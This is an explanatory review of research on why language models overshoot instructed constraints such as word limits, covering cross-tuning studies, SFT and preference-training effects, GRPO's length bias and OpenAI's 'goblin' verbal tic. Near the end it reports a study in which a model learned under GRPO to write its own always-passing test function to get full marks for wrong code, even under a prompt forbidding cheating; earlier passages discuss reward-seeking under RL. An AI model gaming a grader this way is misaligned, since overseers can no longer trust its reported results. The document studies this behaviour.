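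If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them can earn a reward in just 1% of the training, while a habit that works on all of them can earn one throughout. The habit can therefore become dominant even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simplified mathematical model, similarly concludes that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier finding that reward-seeking grows during reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3.

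Writing at length could be a general habit of this kind. Extra explanation may improve answers to medical questions, programming problems and requests for advice, so training on all three would reinforce the habit even if none of the judges preferred length. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on either one kind of task or twenty, rewarding only correctness and using the same number of updates. They would then count how often each copy violates word limits on the same prompts.

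## Ruling out pretraining, supervised data and the training algorithm

Hitchhiking happens while a judge is scoring answers, but a model can also learn to break constraints from parts of its training that involve no judge. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these parts on cognitive biases, political stances and safety behavior, but none of these studies measures constraint violations under different judges. They can show that a tendency can arise without a judge, and sometimes at which stage, but not how much a judge contributed to any model's overshoot.

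### Exchanging the instruction data

Two chatbots may have different habits because their base models differ or because developers fine-tuned them on different examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separate these causes by cross-tuning, which means fine-tuning each of two base models on both its own instruction data and the other's. Greater similarity between models with the same base would suggest that habits come from pretraining, while greater similarity between models tuned on the same dataset would suggest that they come from the data.

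The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 contains conversations between users and assistants, and Flan is a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

They then tested each model for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model in one prompt what level of resources to allocate to some purpose. In another, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average responses to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

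Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how well these lists grouped by base model or by dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The researchers also calculated it from the models' scores on 6,000 individual scenarios.

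| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The models clustered more by base model than by data. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

But 0.104 is a low score. On the 32 biases, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, compared with about 4% for models with the same data. Some scores also varied a lot between random seeds, so the researchers needed several runs of each combination.

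"Pretraining" here includes architecture and size as well as training text, since OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in all three. The experiment compares the effect of the base model with that of the supervised data, and it does not use a judge.

### Base models that ignore misleading cues

A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. They asked each question once without a cue and once with a misleading one, such as a user's stated belief that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the cue's wrong answer with it.

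| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed the cues. The counts may exaggerate the difference, because a model that gets fewer plain questions right has fewer answers to flip. For OLMo 2, the researchers also report the flip rate among questions the model had answered correctly, which still rose from 5.3% for the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

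Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cues' effect inside the models. For each type of cue, they averaged a model's internal activations over the prompts where it flipped and subtracted the average over the prompts where it resisted:

$$d = \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}$$

A prompt's position along the resulting direction helps predict whether the model will flip. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a flipped prompt lies further along the direction than a resisted one, where 0.5 is guessing. In the tuned models, the directions were more accurate than guessing by 0.20 to 0.31. Subtracting a direction while the model answered restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of flips, so the directions affect behavior.

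Most base models flipped too rarely for the researchers to find directions in the same way, so they tested whether a base model's activations could separate the prompts on which the tuned version flipped from those on which it resisted. Some of this separation could reflect how hard the questions were, so they subtracted the accuracy they got from the same questions without cues. In the four base models that rarely flipped, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.09.

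The researchers conclude that tuning strengthens the directions three- to fivefold. That figure is rough because they compared the tuned models with random guessing but the base models with the cue-free questions. The signal in the base models was clearest when the user suggested an answer, so these models seem to register the suggestion even though they rarely follow it.

### How both findings can hold

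Cross-tuning compares fine-tuned models with one another, while Gupta and colleagues compare tuned models with untuned ones. The invented figures in the table show how the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Each figure is the share of responses that end with an unrequested summary.

| | No instruction training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2% | 40% | 44% |
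| Base model B | 2% | 10% | 14% |

Instruction training raises the rate in every case, by 8 to 42 points, so someone who compares tuned with untuned models will conclude that tuning causes the habit. Someone who compares the four tuned models will conclude that the habit depends mainly on pretraining, because swapping the base models changes the rate by 30 points and swapping the datasets changes it by only 4. In this example, instruction training brings out the habit and the base model determines how strong it becomes.

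Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one of their two measures, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and −0.32 afterwards, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base model showed much bias, and fine-tuning moved them in opposite directions. After the researchers swapped the models' fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models still had positive ones.

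A jump in overshoot after pretraining would therefore not rule out the base model as part of the cause. It would not point to a judge as the cause either, because the jump may come from SFT, where most of the change in OLMo 2 occurred. OLMo 2's directions predicted flips almost as accurately after SFT (0.755) as in the finished model (0.759), although this is only one model's training history.

The Qwen result complicates any comparison that starts from a base model. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so its base version may have learned chatbot behavior. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation but could not test it. This possibility matters for the wider evidence on judges because nearly all the training experiments Gupta and Joshi surveyed used a Qwen model.

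### Explicit constraints often improve after pretraining

Unlike cue-following, overshoot is more common in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, the base version of Llama 3 8B broke 71.6% of word limits on one set of prompts, with answers averaging 1,935 words. The instruction-tuned version broke 7.0%, with answers averaging 145 words. On a different set of prompts, the rates were much closer, at 27.9% for the base version and 20.0% for the tuned one. Some of the base models' overshoot occurs because they tend to keep generating text after an answer, which has little to do with how they treat instructions.

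OpenAI's InstructGPT models are an early example of the same improvement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers and used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against it. The contractors found that the resulting models followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3 did.

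This is a counterexample to the broad claim that training on human feedback makes models worse at following constraints. It is weaker evidence on whether a judge's bias causes violations, since the comparison with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of SFT and PPO. Suppose GPT-3 broke 60% of limits, SFT reduced that to 15%, and training against the judge raised it to 20%. The finished model would be far better than GPT-3 even though training against the judge had increased violations. Comparisons between Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions have the same limitation.

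Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. A model can evidently get better at following stated constraints and still write too much when the prompt states none.

### What supervised data can do without a judge

SFT can change a model's habits in ways that the developers who chose the examples did not intend. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' political and social stances through training. They ran SFT on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using either WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They saved checkpoints throughout training and asked each one 550 questions across 11 topics, including questions about whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral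 or opposed.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, so supervised examples can also pass on tendencies that an earlier model learned from its own judge.

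The researchers then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy) on two widely used preference datasets. They describe the further changes as minimal, which is fair for most of their results. However, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, a bigger shift than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the preference data. The preferred and rejected answers expressed much the same stances and differed mainly in style, including verbosity. A judge trained on such pairs is unlikely to learn to favor one stance over another, but it may well learn to favor longer answers. The finding that SFT sets most of a model's stances therefore doesn't apply to overshoot.

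To find out when preference training does matter, the researchers built a dataset of strongly contrasting answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, a language model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The table shows how training on the first version affected Llama 3 3B's support for immigration.

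| Algorithm | Change in probability of support |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| DPO | +0.53 |

With a clear enough contrast, preference training can move a model far from its SFT starting point, but how far depends heavily on the algorithm. PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy explains at least part of its null result, because weakening the penalty produced larger changes. DPO strongly reinforced a stance that the SFT model already tended to take, but moved the model only part of the way towards one it rarely took.

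The same preference in a judge could therefore appear to have no effect under PPO with a strong penalty and a large effect under DPO, though which algorithm shows the larger effect may change with their settings.

SFT also dominates in some larger models. In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them SFT but no later training. These models behaved much like the production versions on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on a coding task. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other model families. The tests did not cover word limits or formats, so they don't show whether Gemini's later training affects overshoot.

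### Supervised training that increases violations

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that supervised data can cause violations. The researchers took four small models that already followed instructions and trained them further on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or GRPO with a program that checked the answers. They then measured 15 kinds of behavior, including compliance with explicit constraints on IFEval.

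SFT on mathematics lowered Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and 11.8 points by the end. No judge scored the model's answers during this training, so an increase in violations after a new training stage doesn't show that a judge was involved.

Across all the models and behaviors, SFT changed scores by 5.0 points on average and GRPO by 1.5. The changes went in both directions, so SFT did not simply make the models worse. In the two models tested with an added penalty for moving away from the original model, the strongest penalty cut SFT's average change from 4.7 points to 2.3. Some of the stability of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the penalty that is usually used with it.

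SFT on mathematics is narrow, so a model might lose an ability that the examples never exercise. SFT can also do harm when the examples include constraints. *LARFT* fine-tuned four models on 8,732 examples whose prompts each set a target length. On requests for short texts, Qwen2.5-7B's average error rose from 24 words to 48. IFEval scores fell in all four models, by 3.5 to 10.6 points. The researchers suspect that long examples dominated the training, and that SFT teaches length boundaries poorly because it shows a model only good answers.

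### Preference training that fails to teach a constraint

A model can also keep breaking instructions because of its training method, even when the preference data favor compliance. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. Each completion had to include at least one of ten "agentic" words, such as "confident", and at least one of ten "communal" words, such as "caring".

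Mahesh trained some copies with SFT on 750 compliant sentences and others with DPO on 750 pairs, in which a sentence with both kinds of word was preferred to one without both. After SFT, 99.9% of completions met the two-part constraint. After DPO, only 4.5% did, and about two-thirds contained neither kind of word. Results were similar across three random seeds.

A preference ranking can encode two requirements at once. If completions with both kinds of word are always preferred to the others, the idealized drift formula predicts that such completions will become more common. Mahesh therefore goes too far in arguing that preference pairs cannot teach a model to satisfy both requirements because they express only a ranking. The practical difficulty may have been that the model rarely wrote such completions to begin with.

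The comparison also favored SFT in several ways. A program wrote the supervised examples from 18 templates that already contained the required words, so the model could succeed by imitating the templates. Mahesh used a learning rate four times as high for SFT as for DPO. The prompt did not include the constraint, so a completion that failed the test did not disobey the user's instructions.

DPO can teach models to follow constraints stated in the prompt, as Cai and colleagues' version did with word limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also reduced violations with DPO. It added word limits to the prompts in existing preference pairs and, when only one answer in a pair exceeded the limit, counted that answer as the loser.

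Mahesh's preference data consistently favored compliance, but the trained model still violated the constraint more than 95% of the time. A high violation rate after preference training therefore does not prove that the preferences rewarded violations.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Some training algorithms affect length through a detail of their arithmetic. GRPO turns each answer's score relative to its group's average into an advantage, *A*, and spreads it over the answer's tokens:

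$$\text{push on each token} = \frac{A}{\text{number of tokens in the answer}}$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 400. Training pushes down the probability of each token in the short answer with a strength of 0.01 and each token in the long one with a strength of 0.0025, so it discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, training favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push upwards.

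Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this as a possible reason why answers get longer during reinforcement learning. Many people had read the growth as a sign that models were learning to reason more deeply. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the reward did not depend on length. They compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that leaves out the division by length.

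Answers grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Once the reward rose more slowly, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test questions were also substantially shorter. The algorithm can therefore lengthen answers even when the judge's scores don't depend on length. However, Dr. GRPO also drops a step that rescales scores by their spread within each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

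The original definition of PPO has no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. Researchers who used one of these programs may have had the same length effect in their experiments without knowing it.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives a similar account. It found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones, which fits the idea that the growth comes from how training treats wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO. This is weaker evidence, because hard questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

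Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that treats each answer as a unit when it limits the size of an update. The paper also predicts that answers will get shorter when a model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. If so, the same algorithm could lengthen answers on hard prompts and shorten them on easy ones.

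These experiments concern mathematical reasoning, where no user has set a word limit, but the same arithmetic could affect overshoot because answers that exceed a limit are usually the longer ones. Suppose a judge correctly gives a 46-token answer an advantage of +1 and a 140-token answer an advantage of −1. GRPO then penalizes each token of the long answer only about a third as strongly as it rewards each token of the short one. Training might therefore correct overshoot slowly even when the judge penalizes it.

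Researchers who compare only the SFT model and the finished model could mistake this effect for the judge's bias. A clean run guards against that mistake.

### Can models hit a length when rewarded for it?

If a model overshoots because it can't control the length of its answers, rewarding the right length should make little difference. *LARFT* tested this with GRPO and a program that counts words. An answer scored highest at the target length and lower the further it was from the target, as in Singhal and colleagues' length formula, but here the prompt stated the target. The paper also tested adding a counting exercise, in which the model sees its own answer and learns to state how many words it contains, and called the combination LARFT. The table gives the average error, in words, on requests for short texts.

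| Model | Before training | Word-count reward | Reward plus counting (LARFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Training with the word-count reward alone cut the error by roughly half or more in every model. Much of the original error was therefore not a fixed limit of models this size. But some error remained even after training that rewarded almost nothing else, so keeping exactly to a length does seem hard for them.

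The counting exercise alone hardly changed how well the models hit target lengths. But when the researchers followed it with the word-count reward, the models scored an average of 3.9 points higher on a length benchmark than with the reward alone. Recognizing how long a text is and writing a text of a given length seem to be separate skills, with the first supporting the second.

The experiment can't fully separate inability from habit, because training may teach a skill as well as change what a model tends to do. The error figures also combine answers that were too long with those that were too short, and reporting them separately would help tell the two causes apart.

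A model's inability to count words accurately is a weaker explanation for exceeding a maximum than for missing an exact target. A model that can't tell 45 words from 55 can still stay within a limit of 50 by aiming for 30. In *SciIF*, the model that had exceeded a 300-word limit on a blog post stayed under it after reinforcement learning. In several such cases, it finished early or compressed details, without a word-counting tool.

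Rewarding compliance with one constraint can also reduce compliance with others. The word-count reward lowered Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 85.9 to 73.4, though it had much less effect on the other three models. The program that gave this reward checked only the word count and gave no extra reward for breaking any instruction.

Current frontier models write much less when given a word limit. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limits briefs to 3,000 words and scores their content against a rubric. When the researchers removed the limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about three times as much, so a general inability to control length can't explain overshoot in a model like this. The longer briefs also scored higher (0.562 against 0.485). A judge that used the same rubric and ignored the limit would therefore tend to reward overshoot, even in a model that can write briefly.

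## Tracing a habit of ChatGPT to one reward signal

Outside researchers rarely see the rewards and training data behind a commercial chatbot. OpenAI has both for ChatGPT and used them to find out why its models kept describing ordinary problems as goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, is the fullest public attempt to trace a deployed model's habit to a reward. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) gives an example of the habit. When a writer asked ChatGPT for help with a presentation, it called converting a PowerPoint file "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

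OpenAI blames ChatGPT's habit on a reward it designed for one optional personality. The evidence is fairly good, although OpenAI doesn't report a controlled training run without that reward.

### From a word count to a suspect

OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to add both words to a check of verbal tics. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

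These counts confirm that the model could produce the habit, and training can only reinforce behavior that the model produces. They also make it unlikely that employees had just started noticing words that had always been there. But the counts compare one product with the next, and releases can differ in their pretraining, supervised data and rewards. Users may also ask the new release different things.

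The next clue came with GPT-5.4, when creature words became more common again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which changed the system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

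$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. But a playful prompt could also bring out a trend that doesn't show under a plain prompt, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. As with Baxi's prompt edit, comparing responses under different prompts can't show that a reward was involved, though it helped OpenAI decide where to look.

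### Auditing rewards on saved training outputs

During reinforcement learning, a model writes huge numbers of answers, and developers can save them along with their scores. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. For one reward signal and one dataset *d*, a comparison of this kind amounts to

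$$\text{uplift}_d = \text{average over tasks in } d \text{ of } \left(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here each *r̄* is the average reward for one task's outputs, either those with a creature word or those without one. The reward signal that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is evidence about the judge's preference, and it weakens the explanation that the rewards did not depend on creature words. An audit of saved outputs needs no new training and uses the answers the model learned from. Checking each reward signal separately can identify the one responsible, which a combined score would hide. But investigators have to know what to search for, and the goblin mentions had been noticeable for months before they did.

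The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the uplift was positive, regardless of its size. A share that high is unlikely to be a coincidence. It requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, and 21 coin tosses would produce 16 or more heads only about one time in 75. The most extreme of many reward signals could still look impressive by luck, but OpenAI already suspected its personality training before the audit.

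It is harder to say what the reward favored. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". But OpenAI's outline of the process starts with a reward for playful style, and creature words merely appear in some of the rewarded answers, which would be trait hitchhiking. The audit can't separate these two explanations, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too.

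Soubki and colleagues describe a bird experiment that separated two similar explanations. Male long-tailed widowbirds with long tails might attract more mates because females like the tails or because healthier males grow them. In a study published in 1982, Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully, so the tails themselves mattered. OpenAI could similarly create matched pairs by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in saved answers, then score them again. Also trying "thundercloud" would help show whether the reward favored creatures or any whimsical image.

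The result would affect how to fix the habit. If the reward favored playfulness in general, it could spread another catchphrase even after mentions of goblins were deleted from the training data. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, which suggests that the reward favored something broader than two words.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward couldn't directly explain goblins in answers without that prompt. The investigators therefore tracked creature words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. To illustrate with invented numbers, they might have risen from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% without it.

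The rise occurs during training, so differences between products can't account for it. Pretraining was already over, and the Nerdy prompt can't directly explain a rise in answers written without it. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise with and without the prompt means that training multiplied the odds of using the word by about the same factor in both conditions, as expected if it changed something they share.

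OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. But another reward that favored whimsical writing everywhere could also have raised both rates. The audit makes this less likely, and a clean training run without the Nerdy reward would test it directly.

Controlled experiments suggest that such transfer can happen but does not always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They kept the system prompt fixed in each training run, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. One of the training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table gives averages over three persona prompts.

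| Goblin training | Goblins with the persona prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt produced almost no goblins under other prompts. But when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

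Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, so a habit spreads when training changes that default. OpenAI says the goblin habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If the default persona already had a mild form of it, the Nerdy training could have spread it more easily. This is speculative, since these experiments used supervised examples and much smaller models, and every training answer contained a goblin.

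### The removal test

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because it could have happened without any change to the model's weights. Based on the earlier figures, goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66% if everyone who used Nerdy had simply switched to another personality.

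For later training, OpenAI dropped the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Either change could reduce mentions of goblins, so if a later model rarely mentioned them, researchers couldn't tell which change had worked. The April account doesn't report how often a model trained after both changes mentions goblins.

GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses are left out. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, so a Nerdy prompt can't explain the goblins in its responses. The increase is consistent with a lasting effect of the reward, but OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised data, so the model may have had the habit before any judge scored its answers.

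### How a reward becomes supervised data

Developers often use answers from one model as supervised examples for the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarding a playful style makes a tic more common, some of the resulting answers become supervised examples, and training on them makes the tic even more common.

A simple model shows what this does to the question of cause. Let *p* be the share of answers that mention goblins, and suppose that 40% of the supervised examples come from the previous model. The other 60% mention goblins at a natural rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that supervised training reproduces the rate in the examples and that reinforcement learning with the Nerdy reward then doubles it:

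$$p_{\text{next}} = 2 \times (0.4\,p + 0.6 \times 0.1\%)$$

The first model trained with the reward reaches a rate of 0.2% if all its examples have the natural rate. The rate rises in later models and levels off at 0.6%. The next table shows the developers' options at that point. Filtering means bringing the examples back to the natural rate.

| Nerdy reward | Supervised examples | Goblin rate in the next model |
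|---|---|---|
| Kept | Unfiltered | 0.6% |
| Dropped | Unfiltered | 0.3% |
| Kept | Filtered | 0.2% |
| Dropped | Filtered | 0.1% |

Dropping the reward alone lowers the rate by 0.3 points and filtering alone lowers it by 0.4, but doing both lowers it by only 0.5. The separate effects add up to more than the combined effect because the reward multiplies whatever the examples contain. There is therefore no single answer to what percentage of the goblins came from the reward rather than the data.

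Comparing training stages would be especially misleading for the model trained without the reward on unfiltered examples. Its rate would already be 0.3% after SFT and would stay there during reinforcement learning, so investigators would attribute the habit to the supervised data. They would be right about this model, but the examples contained extra goblins only because a reward had put them into earlier models. Investigators therefore also need to know which model wrote the examples and how developers had trained it.

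The same problem arises with long answers, because a model can learn to give them during supervised fine-tuning from examples written by a chatbot whose own judge favored length.

### When a habit breaks an instruction

Mentioning a goblin doesn't violate an instruction unless someone has forbidden it. The TidBITS writer forbade it only after the goblins appeared, by adding "And don't mention goblins!" to the custom instructions that ChatGPT applies to every conversation.

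OpenAI had also forbidden mentions of goblins in Codex, after employees testing GPT-5.5 there noticed the habit. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words and bans goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints it in full. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the same prompt instructs the model to match the tone of its final answer to its personality. That might encourage a playful model to mention creatures despite the ban.

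Mentioning a goblin when it's irrelevant violates that instruction, but OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 did so. The investigation therefore offers evidence that a reward spread a verbal habit, without measuring whether the reward made a model worse at following instructions.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the ban removed, so users could run the same tasks with and without the ban to measure how well it works. To find out whether the habit is unusually hard to suppress, researchers could also ban another figure of speech that GPT-5.5 uses about as often. If the model broke both bans equally often, the reward might have made mentions of goblins common without making the ban on them harder to obey.

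Smaller experiments suggest that a rewarded habit can override a constraint. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write software tools through reinforcement learning. Code with several helper functions tended to earn high rewards at first, and the model wrote more of it. By the sixth training step, its code was so elaborate that the function named in a tool's description no longer matched any function in the code. The researchers think the model applied a successful style even where it broke the rule that the names match, though they infer this from the course of training.

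Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The model could get full marks for a wrong solution by writing its own test function that always passed. Before training, the model never did this. After training with a prompt that described an expert programmer, it cheated on 49.8% of problems when given the same prompt and on 53.6% when given a prompt that forbade cheating.

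In another set of runs, Zhao and colleagues left the loophole open but penalized changes to the model's answers when it had no system prompt. The cheating rate stayed at or below 0.2% under all four test prompts, including the one that forbade cheating, and the model still got better at solving the problems. Whether the faulty reward led to frequent violations therefore depended on the training method.
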